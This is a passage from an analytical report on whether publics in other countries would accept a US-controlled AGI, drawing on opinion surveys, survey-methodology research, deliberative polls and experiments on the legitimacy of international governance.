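Surveys about "AI" mostly measure opinions of chatbots and other familiar products. A few have asked about AGI or more powerful systems, but mostly about the technology itself rather than who would control it.

*Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reported on online interviews that Ipsos conducted in February and March 2025 with 13,515 internet users in 16 economies, including Canada, Great Britain, Japan and South Korea. Ipsos described AGI to respondents as AI "designed to learn, think and perform at similar levels to humans on most tasks", and superintelligence as AI that can surpass humans on generally all tasks.

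| Type of AI | Trust very much | Trust in total |
|---|---|---|
| AI overall | 11% | 52% |
| Narrow AI, for specific tasks | 11% | 51% |
| AGI | 11% | 46% |
| Superintelligence | 10% | 40% |

Trust falls only gradually as AI becomes more powerful. Four in ten people say they trust AI that could outthink everyone alive, and the share who trust it very much is almost the same as for ordinary AI. Many respondents probably answered each question with their general feeling about AI. Others may have pictured a system that someone had already made safe.

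The question also doesn't specify who owns the AGI. A Kenyan who trusts AGI in general might also trust an American one, or might have been imagining a Kenyan one. The results for AGI combine all 16 economies, so they don't show whether Canadians, Japanese or South Koreans differ from everyone else.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that their own government needed to do more to regulate AI. Support was nearly uniform, from 80% in North America and Latin America to 86% in Africa. A few weeks later, Ipsos found that at most 40% of Canadians and 31% of Americans trust their governments on AI. Together, the results imply that many North Americans want more regulation from governments they don't trust. If the same people had answered both surveys, this would be true of at least four in ten North Americans. They may think their own government would regulate AI poorly but still prefer it because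 it is the only one they can vote out.

*Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a YouGov poll that asked people in Britain directly about a ban. According to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 60% of the 2,344 adults polled favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and 87% backed laws that would make developers prove their systems safe before release. At least 47% must have supported both, which is consistent, since someone who wants a ban may also want safety tests in case the ban never comes.

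Only 9% of Britons in the YouGov poll trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest on AI regulation. The Melbourne study, however, found that somewhere between 46% and 60% of Britons had confidence in big technology companies. That figure includes people with only "moderate" confidence, and the question was about developing and using AI, whereas YouGov asked about powerful individuals and the rules that would bind them. Britons may think that OpenAI builds good products and still not want its chief executive to influence the law.

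The 60% support for a ban comes closest of these results to a rejection of AGI, but it isn't a rejection of American control in particular. Supporters of the ban might object just as strongly to a British AGI, or might prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one if they thought somebody was bound to build it. A British law also could not stop an American company from developing AGI in California.

Elsewhere in Europe, opinion seems less settled. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries (Dessewffy 2026, *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*). In Britain, 46% said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or unsure about AI's merits.

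Dessewffy concludes that Europeans want rules rather than bans. That may be true of AI as a whole, which many of them use every week, but the article gives no figures on support for a ban. The conclusion also doesn't conflict with the British poll, because a person can use ChatGPT at work and still want to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2023 *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* covers nine countries, including Canada and Japan. The British government commissioned it before hosting a summit on AI safety. It reports widespread support for safety testing, but people could want testing whether the United States, their own country or an international body ran the AGI.

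None of these surveys measured whether people would accept a US-controlled AGI, and none has results on a national AGI project, a project shared among allies, or a treaty to pause development. The British figures show that many people may object to the technology whoever controls it, and the figures on regulation show that many would like their own country to have a say. But we can't tell from either set of figures how a Canadian would choose between an American AGI, a jointly governed one and none at all.

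### What governments proposed in late 2026

Several leaders proposed international rules in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks during its 2027 G20 presidency (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line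 in the sand*, 2026). All three proposals fit broad public support for international rules, and the Paris Call resembles the joint regulation that 71% backed in the Melbourne study. But the Paris Call is much weaker than the international law that people said they wanted, and it doesn't bind the two countries most likely to build an AGI.

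## How much do these surveys reveal about people's considered views?

Many of the people who told Pew how much they trust the United States to regulate AI had apparently never heard of AI. In India, 81% gave an opinion of American regulation, but only 46% said they had heard or read even a little about the technology. So at least 35% of Indian adults gave an opinion on American regulation of AI without claiming to know about AI. The surveys are fairly good evidence of how people feel about the United States, but much weaker evidence of what they would think about American control of AI after careful thought.

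### Do survey answers reflect real opinions?

Since 1964, political scientists have argued about how well survey answers reflect considered views. That year, Philip Converse published a study of voters who had answered the same questions several times between 1956 and 1960. Many of them changed sides between interviews, apparently at random. Converse concluded that large parts of the public "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians had fought over for years, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote him. Researchers call answers given without such beliefs "nonattitudes".

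Christopher Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) instead attributes nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to vague questions and answer options. For example, a Dutch nurse with firm views might take "regulate AI" to mean rules for OpenAI in one interview and rules for Dutch hospitals in the next, so her answer could change even though her views had not. Zaller and Feldman proposed a third explanation, that people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever comes to mind.

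In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) gave people the same two-way choice twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if people had answered by coin toss. Better wording did not reduce this share. Jenke and King think much of this switching comes from randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing A was the best strategy, but 45% split their votes.

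If everyone were equally changeable, a 23% rate would mean that each person gives their usual answer about 87% of the time. Most people would then have a real preference, and national results would be steadier than individual ones because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. But these experiments mostly concerned the kinds of candidates and policies that voters often judge. Converse's explanation is more plausible for a Kenyan who has never heard of AI and has to rate American regulation of it.

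*Attitudes, No Opinions, and Guesses* (2017) uses questions about the Vietnam War to show how guessing can bias survey results. Suppose that 60% of a country's people have an opinion, and only 20% of those people trust the United States. If the other 40% guess evenly between yes and no, the poll will show 32% trust. If four in five of the guessers say yes to please the interviewer, it will show 44%.

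### How much have people heard about AI?

In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, the share of respondents who had heard or read a lot about AI ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya. The last column below gives the smallest possible share who rated the United States but did not say they had heard of AI.

| Country | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | Not sure about the US | Rated the US without having heard of AI |
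|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 11% | 27% | 0% or more |
| South Korea | 21% | 21% | 16% | at least 6% |
| Turkey | 19% | 25% | 9% | at least 20% |
| South Africa | 30% | 34% | 15% | at least 24% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 32% | 8% | at least 29% |
| Kenya | 12% | 49% | 19% | at least 32% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 43% | 12% | at least 33% |
| India | 14% | 35% | 11% | at least 35% |

Across the 24 foreign countries, the share of people who have heard a lot about AI is almost unrelated to the share who are unsure about the United States (the correlation is about −0.1). The Japanese have heard the most and are also the most unsure, while only 8% of Nigerians are unsure. "Not sure" answers seem to depend more on how willing people are to admit doubt than on how much they know, so a low "not sure" figure doesn't show that a public has made up its mind.

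The same problem affects people's opinions of their own governments. In India, 89% of people trust their country to regulate AI, but this partly reflects general confidence in the country, since at least 43% of Indians trust India to regulate AI but did not say they had heard of AI.

Awareness figures also depend on which answers a survey offers. In June 2025, 47% of Americans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. Two months later, the figure was 30% in a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which also let people answer "some". Neither question measures what people know. Awareness is growing, as Lippert reports from Pew's 2026 survey, so fewer people should have to guess in future.

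### How much does the wording matter?

Adding a few words to a survey question can change the answers a lot, even when the question is about war. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment that asked whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam developed elsewhere. Support for sending troops was about 15 percentage points higher among a random half of respondents, whose question included the words "to stop a communist takeover".

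No pollster seems to have run an experiment like this on American leadership in AI. Comparing separate surveys is less reliable, but Americans' distrust was 11 points higher when Ipsos asked about the government regulating AI "responsibly" than when Pew asked about "the United States" regulating it "effectively". Distrust of the government to regulate AI was another 9 points higher, at 67%, in a later Pew survey, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), though some of that last increase may be a real change of opinion.

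People abroad also answer differently when asked about products. In the median foreign country, 50% distrusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 19% of Public First's foreign respondents distrusted American AI models. The two surveys covered different countries a year apart, but the 31-point gap probably also reflects the different questions.

Asking who should "lead in AI" is ambiguous, because "lead" can mean being ahead or being in charge. A Brazilian might be glad for the United States to stay ahead of China but not want it to decide which AI systems Brazil may use. Even the simpler question of who is more advanced leaves many people unsure. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026), 29% of American men and 37% of women were not sure.

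In 2025, 36% of Australians told the Lowy Institute that they trusted the United States to act "responsibly in the world", and 30% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. The Lowy question doesn't mention AI, yet the results were similar, so many Australians may have answered both questions based on their general view of the United States.

### Who is missing from the surveys?

Online polls over-represent educated city dwellers in countries where much of the population is offline. Some also use better methods for Americans than for everyone else. For its autumn 2025 survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) recruited Americans through its KnowledgePanel, which draws on random samples of addresses. In the other 20 countries, including India and Nigeria, it used online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people as they browse websites. Pew's face-to-face interviews are a better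 guide to opinion in India and Nigeria.

Translation can also change a question's meaning. French uses "confiance" for both trust and confidence, and the usual Japanese word for regulation, "kisei", also means restriction. Japanese respondents may therefore be rating how well the United States would restrict AI, a narrower task than the English question describes. This could make comparisons between Japan and Britain misleading. Comparisons between the United States and China within Japan are less affected, because each respondent hears the same words about both countries.

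Under authoritarian rule, people may also hide what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) by giving people a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with. A random half saw a list that also contained a statement of support for the Communist Party, so the researchers could estimate support without knowing any one person's view. Estimated support was between 50% and 70%, compared with over 90% when they asked directly.

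Fear probably distorts survey answers most when people are asked about their own governments, since criticising Washington is safe in most countries. But where the government is hostile to the United States, people who admire America have a reason to keep quiet, so polls there could understate trust in the United States.

Most of the relevant surveys leave out China. Pew's 2025 survey also left out Russia and every Arab country, and included only three countries in Africa. Leaving out the Gulf states is important because a rich government there could buy American AI on a large scale without asking its public.

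### Is trust on AI just a general opinion of the United States?

Pew asked the same people what they thought of the United States in general and how much they trusted it to regulate AI. The table shows the 2025 results for 11 countries.

| Country | Favourable opinion of the US | Trust the US to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 78% | 79% |
| South Korea | 61% | 58% |
| Poland | 55% | 37% |
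| South Africa | 50% | 50% |
| Indonesia | 48% | 54% |
| Italy | 47% | 32% |
| Canada | 34% | 33% |
| Germany | 33% | 33% |
| Mexico | 29% | 24% |
| Turkey | 25% | 23% |
| Sweden | 19% | 25% |

The figures for favorability toward the United States and trust in it on AI are within 6 points of each other in nine of the 11 countries, and the correlation is about 0.9. The United States' popularity in a country therefore predicts the AI result quite well. Poland and Italy are the exceptions. Many Poles like America but don't trust it on AI, so the AI question seems to measure something separate there.

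Similar national figures can also hide differences between individuals. Pew's breakdown of the Turkish answers implies that about 14% of Turks both like the United States and trust it on AI, 11% like it but don't trust it on AI, and 9% trust it on AI but don't like it. More Turks therefore hold only one of these opinions than hold both. Some of that mismatch may come from the randomness that Jenke and King describe, so the real overlap is probably larger.

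Researchers could use Pew's individual responses to separate trust in the United States on AI from general opinion of the country. They would first predict each person's trust on AI from their general opinion of the United States and their confidence in its president, then add their views of AI and their trust in China and the EU to regulate it. If the additions barely improved the prediction, the AI question would mostly be measuring general opinion. If they improved it a lot, people would have to be thinking about AI or about regulators too.

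A stricter test would compare people who like the United States equally but differ in how far they trust it on AI. If those who trust it more were more willing to let their local hospital depend on an American model, the AI question would measure something that favourability doesn't. No published study appears to have done either analysis.

### Why the results are still worth taking seriously

Different pollsters keep finding the same things, which wouldn't happen if most people answered at random. Pew, Gallup and the Lowy Institute used different questions and samples, and all found that confidence in the United States had fallen since 2024. Countries also tend to keep a similar rank from year to year. For the 11 countries in the table above, the rank correlation between favourable opinion in 2025 and in 2026 is about 0.8, even though opinion fell by 12 points or more in six of them.

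Opinions also change among the people one would expect to react to events. After the war with Iran began, Nigerians divided by religion over the United States more neatly than they would have if they had been guessing.

This evidence all concerns general opinion of the United States. There is less evidence about AI specifically, because Pew hasn't asked about trust in American regulation of AI twice in the same countries. The best evidence is that in countries where people trust ChatGPT more, they also tend to trust American regulation of AI more, although this too could reflect their general opinion of the United States.

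General opinion of the United States may still be a good guide to how people would first react to a US-controlled AGI. If Indonesia's government announced tomorrow that its ministries would rely on one, most Indonesians would have no existing view of AGI and would probably start from what they thought of the United States. It is much harder to predict whether they would feel the same after a year of public debate.

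### What happens when people learn more?

Deliberative polls try to find out what people would think if they had time and information. Researchers survey a sample of the public, then give the participants balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small groups, question experts, and take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without deliberating, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news.

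*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a community forum on AI chatbots that Stanford University ran with Meta in October 2023. The forum had 1,545 participants in four countries. The table shows the share who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
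| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |

Participants became more positive about AI in every country, but the countries' ranking stayed the same. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose by over 11 points in Spain and the United States, so participants didn't simply come to like AI more. These moderate changes after a weekend of discussion suggest that the first answers reflected some real opinion.

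The largest of these changes was about 9 points. If deliberation moved that share of people from distrust to trust in American regulation, or the other way, net trust would change by about 18 points. That would be enough to reverse the balance in six of the 24 foreign countries in Pew's 2025 survey (Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Poland, South Africa and the UK), but not in France or Nigeria. Opinions about a foreign power could, however, move further than opinions about chatbots.

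The participants were probably not typical, though. Chang and colleagues call them highly representative, but they came from YouGov's volunteer panels, and fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed took part. About 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while only about 17% of all American adults had used ChatGPT that year. The 17% estimate is based on Pew Research Center's finding that the share had roughly doubled to 34% by 2025.

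A second forum, held in October 2024, had the same bias, which limits what it can show about the countries where Pew's respondents knew least about AI. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, large majorities of participants had already used AI. Yet a few months later, fewer than half of Indians told Pew they had heard of it. Participants in several countries became more positive about AI, but they still struggled with technical points such as why models make things up.

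Deliberation may matter most for the conditions people attach to their answers. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*). A poll that offered only "trust" and "distrust" would have missed these conditions. People abroad might likewise reject a US-controlled AGI in general but accept one under certain conditions.

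None of the projects in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* is about which country should lead. A deliberative poll on that question would be hard to run fairly because the results could depend on who wrote the briefing. An American official, a Chinese official and a Brazilian one would describe the June 2026 order to Anthropic very differently, and experts disagree about what an AGI could do. Researchers could randomly assign groups to briefings by different authors. If the groups' opinions were similar after deliberation, they would be better evidence of considered views than any survey so far.

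## What would make people in other countries more willing to accept a US-controlled AGI?

No known survey has asked people abroad what would make them accept a US-controlled AGI, so any answer must be inferred from experiments on other kinds of power exercised across borders. The experiments suggest people would resist an American AGI less if they thought it was safe, if decisions about it were open and other countries had a say in them, and if someone they trusted in their own country vouched for it. Most of the measured effects are small compared with the recent fall in opinion of the United States.

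### What raises confidence in international organisations

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 adults in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016. They asked each person to rate their confidence, from 0 to 10, in the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They first told random groups one good thing about the organisation, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. They gave a control group no such information.

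| What the researchers said about the organisation | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| It is good for democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| It gives countries an equal say | 0.256 |

All six statements raised confidence by more than chance would explain. The statement about an equal say raised it the least, which is surprising because giving other countries votes is the most obvious way to share control of an AGI. But the gap between the statements about an equal say and equal benefits could well be due to chance, since each group had only about 820 people.

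These effects are modest. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points (a guess), a rise of 0.5 would move about 8 people in 100 from below the middle of the scale to above it. The share of Canadians with a favourable opinion of the United States has fallen by more than twice that much since 2024. Dellmuth and colleagues think that living with an institution for years would affect people more than one sentence in a survey does. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much more.

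The results also depended on the organisation. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, but only the two about openness and democracy raised confidence in the UN's work on conflict, and none did for its work on climate change. People may hold the IMF to more standards because it has far more authority over countries than the UN's climate body does. An American AGI could have much more authority than the IMF, in which case people abroad might care about nearly everything on the list. Or people may have known less about the IMF, so new information changed their minds more easily, which would also apply to AGI.

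Giving an international system more authority does not seem to put people off by itself. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, described a system for making international climate policy to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. The versions varied in whether countries decided by consensus or majority vote, and in whether decisions took effect automatically or needed approval from each national legislature. Under majority voting with automatic effect, Germany could be bound by a rule it had voted against and the Bundestag had never approved.

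On average, neither change significantly affected how legitimate people thought the system was. They recognised that their country would lose control over climate policy, so they had understood the descriptions. The versions with more authority seemed more legitimate to people who took more interest in international politics.

Germans might still mind losing control to Washington, because Germany had a vote in every version of the climate system and would have none under sole American control of an AGI. An earlier study by Tana Johnson, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, found that organisations seem less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. Both results can be true if people accept that their country will sometimes lose a vote but resent a country that cannot be outvoted.

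Similar preferences appear outside the rich democracies. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* reports a survey experiment that varied nine features of the UN in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. It found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving control to bodies that represent the citizens of every country more directly. This suggests that many people will accept a strong institution if they think they share control of it.

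### Who vouches for the arrangement

People abroad would mostly learn about an American AGI from politicians, companies and campaigners, who would disagree about it. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) tests how much such messages matter. It reports a January 2015 survey of almost 10,000 people in Germany, the UK and the United States about the UN, the IMF, the World Trade Organization, and either the EU or the North American trade agreement NAFTA. Randomly assigned groups read praise or criticism of these bodies attributed to their own government, most civil society organisations or the bodies themselves.

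Praise raised confidence by 0.240 on the 0–10 scale, and criticism lowered it by 0.277. Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence by 0.356. Confidence did not change significantly when an organisation praised itself, but fell when it admitted a failing.

An American president who said the country's AGI was safe and fairly run would therefore probably persuade few people abroad. A Brazilian consumer group that had examined the system and said the same might persuade more. The comparison is loose, since the US government is not an international organisation, but in both cases the praise comes from someone with an obvious interest in giving it.

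Foreign governments could also turn their own publics against an American AGI, some more easily than others. In the experiment by Dellmuth and Tallberg, criticism from a person's own government lowered confidence only among people who identified with a governing party, and it had more effect on people who trusted the government. Official opposition could therefore reduce acceptance more in Mexico, where most people trust the government to regulate AI, than in Japan, where far fewer do.

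Each participant read only one message about each organisation. In a real debate about AGI, people would hear both praise and criticism, and critics would have a slight advantage if the two were equally common.

### Experiments on rules for AI

The most recent experiment on AI governance, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), covered rules for present-day uses of AI. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. It used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in work, policing and warfare.

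The proposals varied in their aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), in who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

| Feature that people preferred | Alternative | Advantage, all seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Innovation | 12 points |
| Government authorities | Technology firms | about 3 points |
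| International level | National level | about 3 points |

These figures are gaps in how often people chose a proposal. They slightly understate the preferences, because any one feature, such as the aim, was the same in both proposals in about 43% of pairs. The 12-point gap means that when one proposal put safety first and the other innovation, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. When one proposal had international rules and the other national ones, people chose the international rules only about 53% of the time.

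People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules for AI to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. In most countries the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, so it might also be stronger for an AGI with military uses. People who did not want their country to give up sovereignty to solve global problems had essentially no preference for international rules.

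The least popular combination was national rules that technology firms develop to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg think this is roughly the current American approach. If so, many people abroad dislike how the United States regulates AI, whatever they think of the country, and the US government could win some of them over by putting safety first.

The small preference for international rules doesn't show how much Germans would mind American control of an AGI, because none of the proposals gave power to a foreign country. A German who chose "national level" was presumably thinking of rules made in Berlin. The results therefore don't show that people care four times as much about safety as about who is in charge, or that the United States could keep control of an AGI by making it safe enough.

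One experiment did name the United States. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They asked people to choose between proposals for an international agreement on AI, which varied in four ways:

- who wrote the proposal (the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together)
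- how many countries took part (40, 80, 120 or 160)
- who enforced the agreement, if anyone did
- what it covered, such as autonomous weapons, job losses or personal data

People in all six countries preferred an AI agreement written by the UN. Even the British and Japanese preferred the UN's proposal to one from the United States, their closest ally, and this was before Donald Trump returned to office. People also strongly favoured broad participation and some form of enforcement. Writing an agreement is a much smaller role than running an AGI, but this is the nearest thing to a direct test of attitudes to American leadership in AI. It suggests that a plan for an AGI would be more popular abroad if it came from the UN than from the United States, even if the contents were identical.

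In the same experiment, respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns, but agreements about personal data got the most support. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why. Perhaps people thought an agreement could protect their data but would not stop anyone from building weapons. If so, people might also support inspection of an AGI because it sounds feasible, even if they care more about something else.

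### Choosing between sole and shared control

Suppose a pollster asks Canadians to choose between two ways of running an American AGI. In the first, the US government alone decides who can use it, and no outsider may inspect it. In the second, the United States still operates the AGI but can cut off a country only if most allied governments vote to do so, and international inspectors can check the safety tests and the records of who has access. If 70% choose the second, the pollster won't know whether they wanted the votes, the inspectors or both.

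A conjoint experiment could separate the two by varying each at random. That gives four arrangements, and each respondent would choose between several pairs. The invented results below show how often people chose each arrangement when it appeared.

| | No inspection | Outside inspection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decides alone | 36% | 52% | 44% |
| Allies vote | 48% | 64% | 56% |
| Average | 42% | 58% | 50% |

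Allied votes raise average acceptance by 12 points, from 44% to 56%, and inspection raises it by 16 points, from 42% to 58%. Because the pollster combined these features at random, neither effect can be due to the other.

In this example, American control with inspectors is slightly more popular than giving allies votes without inspectors. A US government that refused to share control could still gain a good deal of support by letting inspectors in. A survey that compared only the two original packages would not have shown this.

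Average effects can mislead if features work only in combination. If the share were 80% with both votes and inspection and 40% in the other three cases, each feature would have an average effect of 20 points, although neither would have any effect alone. That could happen if Canadians thought votes and reliable information were each useless without the other. Lundgren and Tallberg checked for such combinations in their own data and found that the effects mostly added together.

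A forced choice also can't show whether people would accept any of the arrangements. The overall average is always 50%, even if every respondent hates all four and picks the one they hate least. The pollster would need to ask separately whether Canada should rely on an AGI run that way, or let people answer "neither". Lundgren and Tallberg had people rate each proposal as well as choose, and even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint, though an American AGI might be rated lower.

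With 1,000 Canadians judging five pairs each, the margin of error on each effect would be about 2 points. That would be precise enough to add other features, such as these:

- whether a country gets notice and a chance to appeal before it loses access
- whether the United States has a veto
- whether other countries get a share of the AGI's profits or its medical discoveries
- whether the AGI's military uses are open to inspection

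The first would be particularly useful after the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which gave foreign users neither. But respondents can keep only a limited number of features in mind, and Lundgren and Tallberg used three to keep the comparison manageable. A pollster who wanted to test all of these would do better to split them between several experiments.

### Would the results hold for an AGI?

There are decent reasons to expect some of these results to carry over to AGI. Statements about openness and democracy raised confidence both in the IMF and in the UN's work on conflict, so people may apply some of the same standards to very different institutions. Most people also know as little about how the IMF makes decisions as they do about AGI, so in both cases they have to rely on brief descriptions and on people they trust. The experiments varied both of these.

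The biggest reason for doubt is that other countries might not get to consent to a US-controlled AGI. Countries joined the UN and the IMF by choice, and they can leave, as Britain left the EU. The United States might build an AGI without asking anyone, and other countries might be unable to avoid its effects. Germans in the climate experiment may have tolerated majority voting because they assumed their government would have agreed to it beforehand. If so, the finding that people don't mind losing national control would be very weak evidence of how they would view a power their country never accepted.

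The public would also doubt safeguards that survey respondents take as given. A Canadian who reads that allies can vote on access will probably assume that the United States would obey the vote. But most Canadians no longer call the United States a reliable partner, and if an AGI gave it a decisive advantage, no other country could force it to keep its promises. Inspection might reassure people more than votes, because inspectors could at least report a broken promise. That is a guess, since none of these experiments tested inspection.

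Higher stakes could push opinion in either direction. People might insist on a vote over an AGI because it could affect their jobs and their country's defence, just as they preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare. Or they might accept American control with few conditions because they fear a Chinese AGI.

Good design would also have to overcome a general reluctance to rely on foreign governments. In the survey of Americans by Sargent and colleagues, each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring AI lowered their odds of choosing a foreign government to run it, rather than "none of the above", by about 31%. People elsewhere who care about oversight may be just as wary of the US government. The problem is worse between rivals. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) found that Americans and Chinese both trusted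 their own government most on AI and the other's least. Giving US allies a vote would not reassure the Chinese, because China would not get one.

The directions of these effects are more likely to carry over than their sizes. The finding about self-praise is probably the most likely to carry over, since people have the same reason to discount self-praise whether or not their country has joined anything. The finding about national control is the least likely to carry over.

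Researchers could test how much consent matters with a survey experiment. Every respondent would read about the same American AGI, with the same votes and inspectors, but a random half would be told that their own parliament had approved the arrangement and could withdraw after a year's notice. The other half would be told that the United States had set it up without asking their country. If acceptance were much lower in the second group, experiments on organisations that countries chose to join would be a poor guide to how people would react to an AGI set up without their country's consent.

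## Does distrust of the United States change what governments and users do?

Distrust of the United States has sometimes led other countries to withhold cooperation, mainly on issues that voters follow closely. In March 2003, when most Turks opposed a war in Iraq, Turkey's parliament fell three votes short of letting American troops attack from Turkish territory. But several other governments joined that war against their publics' wishes, and people who object to American surveillance have mostly kept using American technology. Since 2025, European governments have begun to reduce their dependence on American cloud services, though officials seem to be acting on their own worries more than on public opinion.

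### Does foreign opinion affect foreign policy?

The political scientist Joseph Nye used the term "soft power" for a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction, without force or payment. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) tested whether soft power affects policy by comparing what people in 58 countries thought of American foreign policy with what their governments did in 2003.

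The opinions came from polls by Gallup International, a network unrelated to the American company Gallup, between June 2002 and May 2003. Interviewers asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's country. Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the negative share from the positive share. The net scores ranged from minus 56 points in France and Vietnam to plus 79 in Albania.

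They then looked at three decisions that the US government cared about: whether to send troops to Iraq, whether to sign an agreement not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court, and how to vote on 14 UN resolutions that the State Department had listed as important.

| Decision in 2003 | 29 countries with the lowest opinion | 29 countries with the highest opinion | Model estimate as opinion rises |
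|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% → 64.1% |
| Had an immunity agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% → 5.6% |
| UN votes that matched the US vote | 52% | 51% | 47.5% → 55.8% |

The last column shows a statistical model's estimate of how each decision changes when net opinion rises from minus 41 to plus 12 and up to 11 other factors, including trade, aid and alliances, stay the same. The estimated effect is very large for sending troops and small for the other two decisions.

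Goldsmith and Horiuchi think this is because the public cared much more about the war. Newspapers outside the United States ran about ten times as many articles a month on Iraq as on the court, and usually over 20 times as many as on the General Assembly. A Canadian prime minister who sends soldiers to an unpopular war can expect to lose votes over it, but few Canadians know how their country voted on the UN's register of conventional arms.

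The estimate for Iraq is probably too high. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, and the model uses 12 factors to explain which ones did, so a few unusual countries could change the result a lot. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's simpler model, without the other factors, still implies a large rise, from about 20% to 57%.

Neither model adequately accounts for countries that wanted something from the United States. Eight of the 16 countries in the friendlier half that sent troops were formerly communist, and most of those eight hoped to join NATO. The model accounts for existing NATO members but not for applicants. Romanians liked American foreign policy and their government needed American support, so Romania might have sent troops whatever its public thought.

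Goldsmith and Horiuchi checked whether governments had persuaded their publics to support a decision before announcing it. When they excluded the poll taken after the invasion, public opinion still predicted which countries sent troops. They found no sign that public opinion mattered more in democracies, but they studied so few countries that they could easily have missed a difference.

*The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism* (Keohane and Katzenstein, 2005) found little hard evidence that hostile opinion had damaged American diplomacy, sales or tourism. Its findings may differ from Goldsmith and Horiuchi's partly because it counted every country on the American government's list of coalition partners, including some that sent no soldiers. Goldsmith and Horiuchi counted only troops, which are a much better sign of commitment.

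More recently, Plouffe (2025), in *The public and the assembly*, found that governments tend to vote at the UN with countries their publics like, even though few people follow those votes. Plouffe attributes this to governments wanting a coherent foreign policy and officials wanting to protect their careers. But shared interests may lead countries both to like each other and to vote alike, so the link is weak evidence that opinion changes votes.

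### Governments that joined the Iraq war anyway

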